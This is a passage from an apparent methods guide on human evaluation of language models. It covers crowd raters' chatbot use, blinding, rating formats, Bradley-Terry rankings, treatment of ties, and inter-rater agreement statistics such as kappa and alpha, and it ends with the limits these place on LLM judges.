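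More recent evidence comes mostly from surveys. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language-model use. The figure was 60 percent among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. These figures count researchers who had ever noticed a case, and the share of workers who use language models could be much higher or lower. In an earlier study cited in the paper, 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

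These figures are about writing, and a rater who compares two responses usually only has to click, so there is less to gain from using a chatbot. But reading two long responses properly takes several minutes, while pasting them into a chatbot takes a few seconds, so raters still have a reason to use one. It would also be harder to detect, because a click has no writing style. If raters did this, the researchers would unknowingly pay human wages for an LLM's judgments. If they then used those judgments to test how well an LLM judge agrees with people, they would overestimate the agreement.

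Of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model use, 31 had taken precautions. About two thirds of those 31 had warned workers, 61 percent had used attention checks, 32 percent had disabled copy and paste, and 19 percent had added a CAPTCHA. The survey asked only researchers who had seen the problem anyway, so its results don't show how often these precautions work. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that all of the technical hurdles can be bypassed, and that automated agents can now complete whole surveys without a person. Programs that detect machine-written text aren't reliable enough to justify refusing to pay someone.

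Researchers need somewhat different checks for judgments. Prolific has an authenticity check for free-text answers, so researchers could ask raters to explain every tenth judgment in a sentence. Researchers can also run the same pairs through a few popular chatbots and look for raters who agree with one of them much more often than they agree with other people. Such agreement is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that a rater used a chatbot, because a careful rater and a good model will often make the same choice. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses the harder case in which nobody has an answer key.

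One respondent to the survey had given up on large crowds and preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks. This is probably the best defense for judgments too, although nobody seems to have measured it. People paid by the hour gain little by finishing early, and those who expect more work next month risk losing it.

### When hiding the model's name isn't enough

Raters may favor a model they like or expect to be good, so researchers normally remove the models' names. They also show the responses in random order, as Lyu and colleagues did, because otherwise a habit of choosing the first response would always help the same model.

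Raters may still recognize a model by its style. *Self-Instruct* used its own authors as raters, and they could have recognized GPT-3 this way. One model may open with a compliment, put everything under bold headings and finish with an offer to help further, while another writes plain paragraphs. Researchers can delete sentences in which a model names itself and give all the responses the same font and layout, but removing the rest of the style would change what the raters are judging.

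The problem is most obvious when people compare a model with a human writer. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built writing tasks from professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts. In blind comparisons between the professional texts and the responses of three language models, human reviewers judged a model's version better in 10.5 percent of cases. Professionals may write better, but some of these choices may also reflect a general dislike of machine writing, since a reader who has seen a lot of it could probably have identified the human text.

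The response-drift study is a harder case. Aledhari and colleagues call their evaluation blinded, and in a narrow sense it was, because the volunteers rated responses in a spreadsheet that did not name the models. But the same volunteers had collected those responses. Each had opened the web pages of ten models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, pasted in 62 questions one by one, and saved 620 responses.

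Participants would remember which model wrote some of the 620 responses, though not all, and everyone had just seen 62 examples of each model's style. Of the 47 volunteers, 36 already used language models daily in their work. The rules for refusals could also reveal the model, because a participant who met a refusal had to record it and give it a 1, presumably often during collection, with the model's page open on the screen. There were only 82 refusals in 29,140 ratings, so they can't have affected the results much.

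Claude and Gemini averaged about 3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the expert's answer, while the other eight models, including ChatGPT, each averaged 1.8 or 1.9. On the study's 100-point scale, Claude and ChatGPT were 33.5 points apart, but they were only 1.2 points apart on automatic measures of similarity to the same expert answers. Aledhari and colleagues conclude that people perceive a quality that these measures don't capture. That may be true, but raters who recognized and liked Claude and Gemini would have produced the same gap.

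The high agreement between raters doesn't rule this out, because a shared opinion of the models would have made their scores more alike. The 47 volunteers each collected a separate set of responses, so they were not rating the same texts. But Gemini scored highest on reasoning and as badly as the eight weaker models on professional knowledge, and raters who simply favored Gemini would probably have favored it on both. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but we can't tell from this design how much it explains.

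Having someone else collect a single set of responses for all the raters would easily have avoided most of this, and would have saved each volunteer from pasting in 620 questions. To find out whether raters can still recognize the models by their style, researchers can ask them at the end to guess which model wrote which response in a sample of pairs. With two models and 100 pairs, guessing will usually produce between 40 and 60 correct answers. If the raters get 75 right, they could often tell the models apart, and the researchers should report that figure next to the win rate.

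## Choosing the question put to the raters

Raters can give different verdicts on the same two responses, depending on what the researchers ask them. One InFoBench instruction can illustrate this. It requires ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the last review.

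Suppose response A obeys every rule but is dull. Customer 1 says the room was clean, customer 6 says it was dirty, and the rest are much the same. Response B sounds like real guests, one of whom complains that the ice machine kept them awake, but it breaks the rules on length because one review has two sentences and the summary has three.

### Three formats, three verdicts

Absolute ratings could easily produce a tie. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a 4 out of 5 as a response that is mostly accurate and comprehensive but may have slight errors or leave out minor details. A rater could fairly give both responses a 4, A because its reviews contain so little detail and B because of its two slips.

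In a pairwise comparison, most people would probably choose B, since the extra sentences are easy to miss and the dullness of A isn't.

For checklist scoring, someone first splits the instruction into yes/no requirements. InFoBench lists eight for this instruction. Raters check whether the text includes hotel reviews, whether there are exactly ten from ten customers, whether each is one sentence long, whether five are positive and five negative, and whether each begins with the right words. They also check whether a summary follows, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. A meets all eight requirements and scores 100 percent. B meets six and scores 75 percent, because a single review that is too long is enough for a "no".

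Each verdict could be right for some users. A programmer who needs test data in a fixed format can't use B, while a designer who wants realistic text for a travel website would be disappointed with A. Researchers should decide what they want to know before they choose an evaluation format.

### Scores depend on the rater's standard

Pairwise comparison produces a winner even when both models are bad, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues used absolute ratings for *HELM Instruct*. When they wrote, GPT-4's rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena put it above Vicuna-33B but didn't show whether GPT-4 made things up in 1 percent of its responses or in half of them. An absolute rating at least indicates how far a response is from what the rater would consider perfect.

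People have different ideas of what makes a response perfect. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare responses instead of grading them because it is difficult to get so many people to apply the same grading standard, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

One person's standard can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that stayed the same throughout. Visitors could choose a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The last option is in effect an absolute rating within a pairwise comparison. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5 percent in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2024. But among votes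 that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

People had probably got used to better models. The rise also appeared among repeat visitors, although the data identify them only by network address, which several people can share. The data don't include the text of the prompts, so the researchers can't completely rule out that people were asking harder questions, but they found the same rise when they controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty tags.

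An average rating of 3.9 from last year may therefore mean something different from a 3.9 today. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models as a baseline, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. In a smaller evaluation, researchers can mix in some responses from the previous round and check whether the new raters score them lower.

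### HELM Instruct

*HELM Instruct* used seven collections of instructions, which the researchers call scenarios. They took six from AlpacaEval. The seventh, Best ChatGPT Prompts, covers topics such as health, personal life and marketing. They kept only the first message of each dialogue and drew 100 instructions at random from any collection that had more than 100.

The responses came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta. Newer models replaced all of them long ago, so the results are now useful mainly for what they show about the method. The evaluation ran on Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a software framework that went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026.

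Each of the five criteria, from helpfulness to harmlessness, had a multiple-choice question with five written options, worth 1 to 5 points. Two groups of paid raters and two LLM judges answered these questions. Two raters from each group and both judges scored every response, which gave it 30 scores, 20 of them from people.

The researchers recruited the first group on Mechanical Turk. They began with 19 workers who had done well in an earlier study, gave them 17 examples to score, and kept the 16 who were more than 85 percent accurate. The test was lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it was within one point of the researchers' label. Someone who always answered 4 would have been right whenever the label was 3, 4 or 5. The researchers probably relied more on the workers' record, and on monitoring and personal feedback during the work, than on this test. They paid 38 cents per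 response, or $22.80 an hour for someone who took a minute on each.

Scale AI recruited and managed the second group. These workers had to pass a test on the same 17 examples and then stay accurate on hidden test cases.

The LLM judges were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so each also scored its own responses. Their prompts included the same questions the raters answered but left out the guidelines and graded examples to save money. Some differences between the human and LLM ratings may therefore come from the different instructions.

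GPT-4 did best overall, with the highest average in 10 of 20 comparisons (four sets of scores for each of five criteria). It was strongest on helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3 had the highest averages for understandability and harmlessness, often by a narrow margin. A single vote for the better response would have hidden Claude's lead on harmlessness, which might reasonably have mattered more than the overall result to someone choosing a model for a children's website.

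The models had the most room to improve in helpfulness and conciseness, where they scored lowest. Many were close to perfect on understandability, so that question did little to separate them. Researchers who pay for every answer could drop such a question after a trial run and spend the money on more responses.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the scores that the two groups of raters and the two LLM judges gave to the same individual responses. Across all criteria, the correlation coefficients for the pairings ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they show no such pattern. At 0.48, one set of scores accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other.

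Agreement was lowest on conciseness and understandability. The low agreement on conciseness is easy to believe, since people could feel very differently about the seven-step answer to the gym shoe question. The coefficient for understandability may be misleading, because the LLM judges gave most responses a 5. When scores hardly vary, the correlation can be low even if everyone agrees that the text is clear.

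GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk group's and 0.56 with the Scale group's. Averaging the scores within each scenario raised these correlations to 0.85 and 0.90. Averaging cancels out many individual disagreements, so an LLM judge can be useful for comparing averages over hundreds of responses even if its score for any single response is unreliable.

### Checklists in InFoBench

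InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no requirements. A subject expert wrote each instruction and its requirements, and a second expert checked them. The easy set is the 252 instructions from Self-Instruct, which have fewer than three requirements each on average. The hard set has 248 new instructions, which average more than six.

A model's score is the share of all requirements that it meets:

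score = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the response meets requirement j of that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Qin and colleagues call this the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio.

The formula gives more weight to instructions with more requirements. Another InFoBench instruction, which asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, has only three requirements. A model that meets all three, but only four of the eight in the earlier hotel-review instruction, scores 7 out of 11, or 64 percent. Averaging its scores on the two instructions would give 75 percent. The hard set has about half the instructions but 69 percent of the requirements, so it largely determines the overall score.

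The researchers tested whether checklists make raters more consistent by asking three experts in language processing to judge five models' responses to 50 instructions, half from each set. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-13B. The experts first scored each response from 1 to 5 and then went through its checklist.

The researchers could not compare the two kinds of score directly, so they converted both into wins, ties and losses. For each instruction and each pair of models, they noted which response an expert had scored higher. They then measured how much the three experts agreed, correcting for chance.

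| Instructions | Scores from 1 to 5 | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set (25) | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Hard set (25) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| All (50) | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Checklists had a larger advantage on the easy set than on the hard one, although the paper's introduction highlights the hard set. This is a little surprising, because some of the easy requirements are vague. For example, raters must judge whether the hotel questionnaire is "helpful", which is much the same problem as giving a score from 1 to 5.

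The experiment probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the experts always filled in the checklist after scoring the response. Qin and colleagues chose this order so that the checklist would not influence the scores, but it also gave the experts a second look at each response. With more than three experts, half could have used the checklist first. Still, a gap of 0.25 is large, and it makes sense that people agree more easily on whether a summary has two sentences than on whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4.

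Part of that agreement comes from leaving out what people disagree about. The checklist for the hotel reviews has no question about whether they are fun to read. It also gives every requirement the same weight, so starting a review with "Guest 4" lowers the score as much as writing six negative reviews and four positive ones. A review that is one sentence too long counts the same as one that fills a page.

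More seriously, a response can meet every stated requirement and still be false or dangerous. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider truthfulness or harmlessness. Someone who asks how to get the smell out of gym shoes wants accurate advice but doesn't think to ask for accuracy. Checklists work best for instructions that spell out what the user wants, which many ordinary requests don't do.

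### From comparisons to a ranking

With two models, the win rate is enough to rank them. As models are added, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of models. Five models require five absolute ratings per instruction, or ten comparisons if raters see every pair. Ten models require ten ratings or 45 comparisons.

The simplest way to avoid comparing every pair of models is to compare each model with the same reference model. AlpacaEval originally did this with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Each new model then needs only one set of comparisons. But if A beats the reference 80 percent of the time and B beats it 75 percent of the time, raters might still prefer B when they see A and B together, especially if the reference is weak.

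The alternative is to compare various pairs and combine the results with a formula. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) notes, Zermelo first proposed in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength p, and the probability that A beats B is

p_A / (p_A + p_B).

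*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) uses this form to rank programs that recommend products. The section on choosing instructions uses the same formula for prompt tags, with e^θ in place of p.

Suppose raters choose A over B in 200 of 300 comparisons, and B over C in 200 of 300. A must then be twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, so their strengths can be set to 4, 2 and 1. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would work equally well. The model predicts that A will beat C with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, although nobody has compared the two.

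This is very useful for a site like Chatbot Arena, which had more than 50 models by January 2024 and therefore over 1,200 possible pairs. The site can concentrate votes on models that are close together and still rank every model.

But the prediction can be wrong. Suppose raters compare A with C 300 times, and A wins only 180, or 60 percent. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely, about 2.1, 1.4 and 1. With these, A should beat B 59 percent of the time, B should beat C 59 percent, and A should beat C 68 percent. Each figure is about 8 points away from the actual result, though the order is still A, B, C.

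Raters may even prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, for example if A is more accurate than B, B is better organized than C, and C is much friendlier than A. If the preferred model in each pair wins 60 percent of the time and all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts that every pair will split evenly. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* warns that such circular preferences can destabilize or distort rankings. With three or four models, researchers should publish the win rate for each pair next to the ranking, so that readers can see any circular preferences.

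Public leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 100-point lead on this scale means an expected win rate of 64 percent. Chatbot Arena originally calculated Elo ratings, which change after every game, but switched to Bradley-Terry because, according to Chiang and colleagues, it gives better statistical estimates.

### What to do with ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. A common solution is to count each tie as half a win for each model, a method that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes to Chatbot Arena. In the earlier example of 200 comparisons, A won 90, B won 70 and 40 were ties. Counting ties as half-wins makes A's strength 110/90, or 1.22 times B's. Dropping them makes it 90/70, or 1.29 times B's.

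The difference is small here but can grow. If the researchers add 200 easy requests and raters call every one a tie, the half-win method reduces A's advantage to 210/190, or 1.11 times, while dropping the ties leaves it at 1.29. Neither answer is entirely satisfactory, because the easy requests don't help determine which model is better at hard ones, but someone who mostly has easy requests would want to know that the choice of model hardly matters.

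Statisticians have extended the formula to predict ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, a rater calls a tie when the difference between the models falls below some threshold, and in Davidson's, an extra number controls how common ties are. Both assume that ties are most likely between equally strong models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) disputes this, finding that the request predicts a tie better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does. Ties are more common when a request is easy or has an objective answer that both models can find.

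A tie can mean that both responses were excellent or that both were useless. Researchers can learn which by asking whether each response is acceptable before they ask which is better, as the Tülu team did. The two extra questions per comparison are quick to answer because the slow part is reading the responses, which the rater has to do anyway.

### The Fraunhofer comparison

The choice of format would matter less if the formats usually produced the same ranking. In 2025, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany tested whether they do, comparing four formats in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* They also collected spoken and written feedback, which they count as two further methods.

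They gave four models a paragraph from the institute's intranet and asked why the institute conducts listening tests. The models were GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base, all now well out of date. From twenty responses per model, the researchers picked one of the best and one of the worst. Twenty people then judged the eight texts, five people to each format, on up to ten criteria such as correctness, completeness and readability:

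- Some gave each text a score from 1 to 5 on every criterion.
- Some answered yes, no or "I don't know" to whether each text met each criterion.
- Some compared every possible pair of texts, 28 in all, on every criterion.
- Some saw four texts at a time and picked the best and the worst, a method called best-worst scaling.

The researchers paid €12 an hour. To estimate each format's cost, they calculated how many people it would need to reliably detect differences between the four models, and multiplied that number by the average time.

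| Format | Minutes per person | People needed | Estimated cost | Order of the models after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 26 | 32 | €169 | Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 285 | €2,179 | Mistral, Llama, Luminous |
| Yes or no | 33 | 382 | €2,492 | Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 | Luminous, Llama, Mistral |

GPT-4 came first in every format, but the order of the others varied. The paper's text says that Mistral always came last, but its table of best-worst scores puts Mistral second. Another table gives a different best-worst score for Luminous, which would put Luminous third and Llama fourth.

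Popp and colleagues conclude that the choice of method can influence the result, which is plausible, but their data can't establish it. A different group of five people used each format, and the differences among the models below GPT-4 were tiny. On the 1-to-5 scale, for instance, Llama scored 2.89, Luminous 2.81 and Mistral 2.72. Five other people using the same format could easily have produced a different order. The researchers say that five people per format are too few for meaningful comparisons between models.

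The estimated costs have the same weakness. Pairwise comparison looks more than twenty times as expensive as scoring, but it took only 2.3 times as long per person. The rest of the gap comes from the number of people needed, which the researchers estimated from five people per format. Several of the texts were also nonsense. The worst Luminous response consisted of the letters A to E on separate lines. Very few raters are needed to distinguish that from a proper sentence on a 1-to-5 scale, but two competent models would be much harder to tell apart.

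Pairwise comparison was slow mainly because each person had to compare all 28 pairs on ten criteria. They gave 280 answers in 61 minutes, or about 13 seconds each. People who gave scores had only 80 answers to give and spent about 20 seconds on each. A single comparison was quicker than a single score, so comparisons might well be faster in an evaluation with two models and one overall question.

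The interviews are the most useful part of the study. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some people began to skim the texts. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted an option such as "partly true". Many had trouble distinguishing readability from fluency. Nine of the 20 found it difficult to decide whether a text was honest, partly because they would have had to know what its author intended. OpenAI had avoided the word "honest" for a similar reason when it evaluated InstructGPT. Interviewing five people for an hour each is enough to find such problems in a draft questionnaire, and costs €60 at the Fraunhofer rate.

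## Measuring how far raters agree

Raters sometimes disagree, whichever question researchers ask. The simplest way to measure how far they agree is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. This includes agreement by chance: two people who toss coins to choose between two responses will agree half the time, and more often if both coins are biased toward the same model.

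Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

### Two sets of 100 comparisons

Suppose two raters compare model A with model B on 100 instructions, then model A with model C on the same instructions, with no ties allowed.

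| | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose A | 45 | 82 |
| Only the first rater chooses A | 15 | 8 |
| Only the second rater chooses A | 15 | 8 |
| Neither rater chooses A | 25 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.11 |

In the comparisons with B, each rater chose A 60 times out of 100. If their choices had been unrelated, both would have picked A on 36 percent of the instructions (0.6 × 0.6) and B on 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), so they would have agreed 52 percent of the time. They actually agreed 70 percent of the time, which is 18 of the 48 points between chance and perfect agreement, or 0.375. In the comparisons with C, each rater chose A 90 times out of 100. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, and they agreed 84 percent of the time, which is only 2 of the 18 possible points above chance,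 or about 0.11.

Nearly all of the higher figure, 84 percent, comes from both raters usually preferring A. The second rater agreed with only two of the first rater's ten choices of C, but with 25 of the 40 choices of B. These judgments therefore give a reasonable idea of which requests B handles better than A, but almost no idea of which requests C handles better.

The low kappa doesn't cast doubt on the overall result, because both raters preferred A to C 90 percent of the time. That is enough for someone who only wants to pick a model.

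Statisticians have argued about this problem for decades. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an example in which raters agree 90 percent of the time but kappa is −0.05. They compare several alternatives to kappa and recommend the B-statistic. Its value would be 0.51 for the comparisons with B and 0.82 for those with C, whereas kappa is higher for those with B.

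Labeling the same votes differently can even reverse which set of comparisons has the higher kappa. Suppose researchers record whether a rater chose the response on the left or the right, and each model appears on the left half the time. Each rater will then choose "left" about half the time, so chance agreement will be 50 percent, and kappa will be about 0.40 for the comparisons with B and 0.68 for those with C. Raters get credit for knowing that A is usually better only when researchers count votes by position rather than by model. Researchers should say how they counted and publish all four numbers, so that readers can work out any measure they want.

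Raters often give the same answer in most cases, because good models respond acceptably to most requests. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa becomes visibly misleading once about 60 percent of cases have the same answer. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on summaries of court rulings, one set of scores matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11. Fixed cutoffs for kappa are therefore hard to defend. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum and adds that many texts recommend 0.80.

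### More raters and longer scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who judge the same items. For three or more, researchers can use Fleiss' kappa, which requires the same number of judgments on every item but allows different people to judge different items. If three raters vote A, A and B, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is 33 percent. Fleiss' kappa averages this figure over all items and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from each answer's share of all votes. Three raters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so a majority on every item is not evidence that the raters agree more than chance would predict.

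Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when some judgments are missing or some raters did much more work than others. It can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *GreekBarBench* (2025) uses it to measure agreement between two Greek lawyers who scored five models' answers to 87 legal exam questions from 1 to 10 on three criteria, and reports an average alpha of 0.74. When there are two raters and no missing judgments, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa also accounts for the size of each disagreement, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for ratings from 1 to 5.

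### Why published figures are hard to compare

The way ties are counted can change an agreement figure by almost 20 points. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 58 people compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each. On answers to the initial questions, raters agreed 63 percent of the time when ties counted as a third option, and 81 percent when only votes for a winner counted. Random choices would agree 33 percent of the time by the first method and 50 percent by the second. Excluding ties reduced the number of cases from 721 to 479. These figures imply that when at least one rater called a tie, both did only about a quarter of the time.

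*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) also reports agreement under a more generous rule, which counts a tie as agreement with any answer. In one comparison, this rule raised the agreement between two LLM judges from 30.5 to 86.5 percent.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues counted it as half an agreement when one professional called a tie and another chose a winner. People who picked at random from the three answers would score 56 percent under this rule, so the professionals' 71 percent is only 15 points above chance. The researchers considered kappa and alpha less applicable because their scores were ordered from loss to tie to win. This is a weak reason to leave out alpha, which has a version for ordered scales.

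HREF's 67.0 percent comes from another method, in which Lyu and colleagues compared each of the four raters with the most common answer among the other three. If the votes are A, A, A and B, three of the four raters match that answer, so agreement is 75 percent, although only three of the six pairs of raters agree. If the votes split two and two, no rater matches and agreement is 0.

Researchers sometimes mix up these figures. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares the 63 percent agreement on MT-Bench with a random baseline of 50 percent, but the baseline for that figure is 33 percent. The paper also contrasts the 63 percent with the 94 percent agreement on its own test, LLMBar. Because experts had to choose a winner on LLMBar, MT-Bench's 81 percent is the fairer comparison.

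| Study | Task | Raters | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | First answers to 80 varied questions | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Third possible answer | 63% |
| MT-Bench, votes for a winner only | Same | Same | Dropped | 81% |
| Tülu, Wang and colleagues | 332 general instructions | 18 researchers and students; two for each of about 120 comparisons | Half credit | 72% |
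| HREF, Lyu and colleagues | 438 instructions of 11 types | 16 crowd workers, four per pair | Third possible answer | 67.0%, each rater against the other three |
| GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues | Work from 44 occupations, a model's against a professional's | Professionals in the occupation, three per piece of work | Half credit | 71% |
| LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues | Which response follows the instruction, in pairs with a clear answer | Two of the paper's authors, 80 pairs | No ties | 94% |
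| *GreekBarBench* | Legal exam answers, scored from 1 to 10 | Two lawyers | Does not apply | Alpha of 0.74 |

The Tülu and GDPval figures are the easiest to compare, because only they count it as half an agreement when one of two raters calls a tie. They are almost equal, although the Tülu raters judged chatbot responses and the GDPval professionals spent over an hour on each comparison. Expertise may still affect agreement, since the GDPval work was also much harder to judge.

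Raters also agree less when the competing responses are closer in quality. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, agreement may therefore fall even if raters are just as careful. Agreement also varies with the type of request. In HREF, it ranged from 59.5 percent on open questions to 74.3 percent on reasoning about numbers.

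### LLMBar and the reasons for disagreement

LLMBar has 419 pairs of responses, each with one response that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. Zeng and colleagues took 100 pairs from existing collections, and discarded or rewrote any without a clear winner. They built the other 319 to be misleading. For many of these, they found a similar instruction and paired a weaker model's response to the original with a stronger model's or a person's response to the similar one. If the original instruction asks for three synonyms of "happy", the misleading response might be an elegant definition of the word. The researchers then kept the pairs that ChatGPT usually got wrong and checked them by hand.

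Two authors who had not prepared the pairs judged a random sample of 80. They agreed on 18 of the 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of the 60 misleading ones. The sample is small, and both knew exactly what the researchers meant by following an instruction. Still, agreement on 75 of 80 pairs is far higher than in most evaluations, which suggests that careful readers can agree when the question is narrow and one response clearly fails.

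Zeng and colleagues both narrowed the question and removed the unclear pairs, so we can't tell from their result how much each change helped. A narrower question would probably raise agreement less with ordinary pairs.

To find out why their raters disagree, researchers can go back to the disputed pairs and ask the narrower question of which response follows the instruction more closely, with "both equally" as an option. Raters who had split over the two sets of hotel reviews would probably now agree on the dull one, which obeyed every rule. They had disagreed because the original question was vague, and nobody had told them whether the rules or the writing mattered more.

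With the gym shoes, most raters would say that both responses follow the instruction but still disagree about which is better. They differ in taste, or in what they imagine the user needs, and rewording the question won't change that. If raters disagree even about whether a response follows the instruction, the instruction may be ambiguous or one of them may have missed something.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends replacing words like "helpful" with behavior that raters can observe, such as whether a response gives all the information the task requires. That would settle some disputes, but raters could still disagree about what information is required, such as whether a response about smelly shoes needs to mention baking soda.

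### Whether to resolve disagreement

Some researchers settle disagreements by majority vote or discussion, and others keep them as information about different people.

The best argument for settling disagreements is that many of them are mistakes rather than differences of opinion. If a rater overlooks a wrong date, a colleague who points it out improves the data. Majority votes also correct mistakes. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three will be right 90 percent of the time and the majority of five 94 percent. Researchers also need a single correct answer for each item to test an automatic method. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people judged samples separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed on a set of reference answers. The paper reports how often they agreed before the discussion, which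 is essential because agreement is always perfect once every difference has been settled.

Discussion can also change a rater's mind for bad reasons. When MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The raters found it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 percent. Some had presumably noticed their own error, while others may have given way to a confident explanation.

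The argument for keeping disagreement in the data is that a majority vote hides minority preferences. Suppose that, for household questions, 60 percent of people prefer detailed answers and 40 percent prefer short ones. If a hundred people vote on each question, a model that gives detailed answers will beat one that gives short answers on nearly every question. With three raters per question, it will win about 65 percent of the time, which is much closer to the actual 60 percent. But majority voting still treats the minority preference as an error.

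*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests an LLM judge without reference answers. It adds the judge's answers to those of the human raters and uses Krippendorff's alpha to check whether the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This method doesn't treat raters as wrong when they disagree, but a single alpha doesn't show which raters the judge agrees with.

The case for settling disagreements caused by mistakes is convincing, but it doesn't extend to differences in taste. Researchers can calculate a win rate by counting every vote, without settling any disagreements. If they need reference answers, they can use the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and report the rest separately. They should also store each vote with an anonymous rater number. Three votes on one pair can't show whether a disagreement comes from taste or a mistake, but a rater who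 chooses the shorter response in 90 of 100 pairs clearly prefers shorter responses.

### The ceiling for an LLM judge

Disagreement among raters limits how well any substitute for human raters can score. Suppose four out of five people prefer the same response in every pair. Two people chosen at random will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always picks the more popular response will agree with a randomly chosen person 80 percent of the time, which is the highest score possible. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, the best possible judge scores 60 percent and random guessing scores 50, so it takes a lot of data to tell a good judge from a useless one.

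This also explains how an LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. It only has to follow popular opinion more consistently than one person does. On MT-Bench, the 81 percent agreement among humans implies a ceiling of about 89 percent for a judge's agreement with a person, and GPT-4 reached 85. That figure excludes ties, which helped GPT-4 because the researchers counted its answer as a tie whenever it changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses. In HREF, the automatic method scored 69.4 percent against 67.0 for people, but Lyu and colleagues had used the same judgments to pick the best method for each type of request, which slightly inflates the result.

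*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges against the level of agreement between humans, and 27 passed. A judge that passes can still make different mistakes from people. Weak judges are easier to spot on pairs with a clear answer, where human raters agree much more often. The best GPT-4 judge averaged 82.8 percent on LLMBar's misleading pairs, compared with 95 percent agreement between the two experts. Judges based on some weaker models did worse than chance.

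### When raters agree and are wrong

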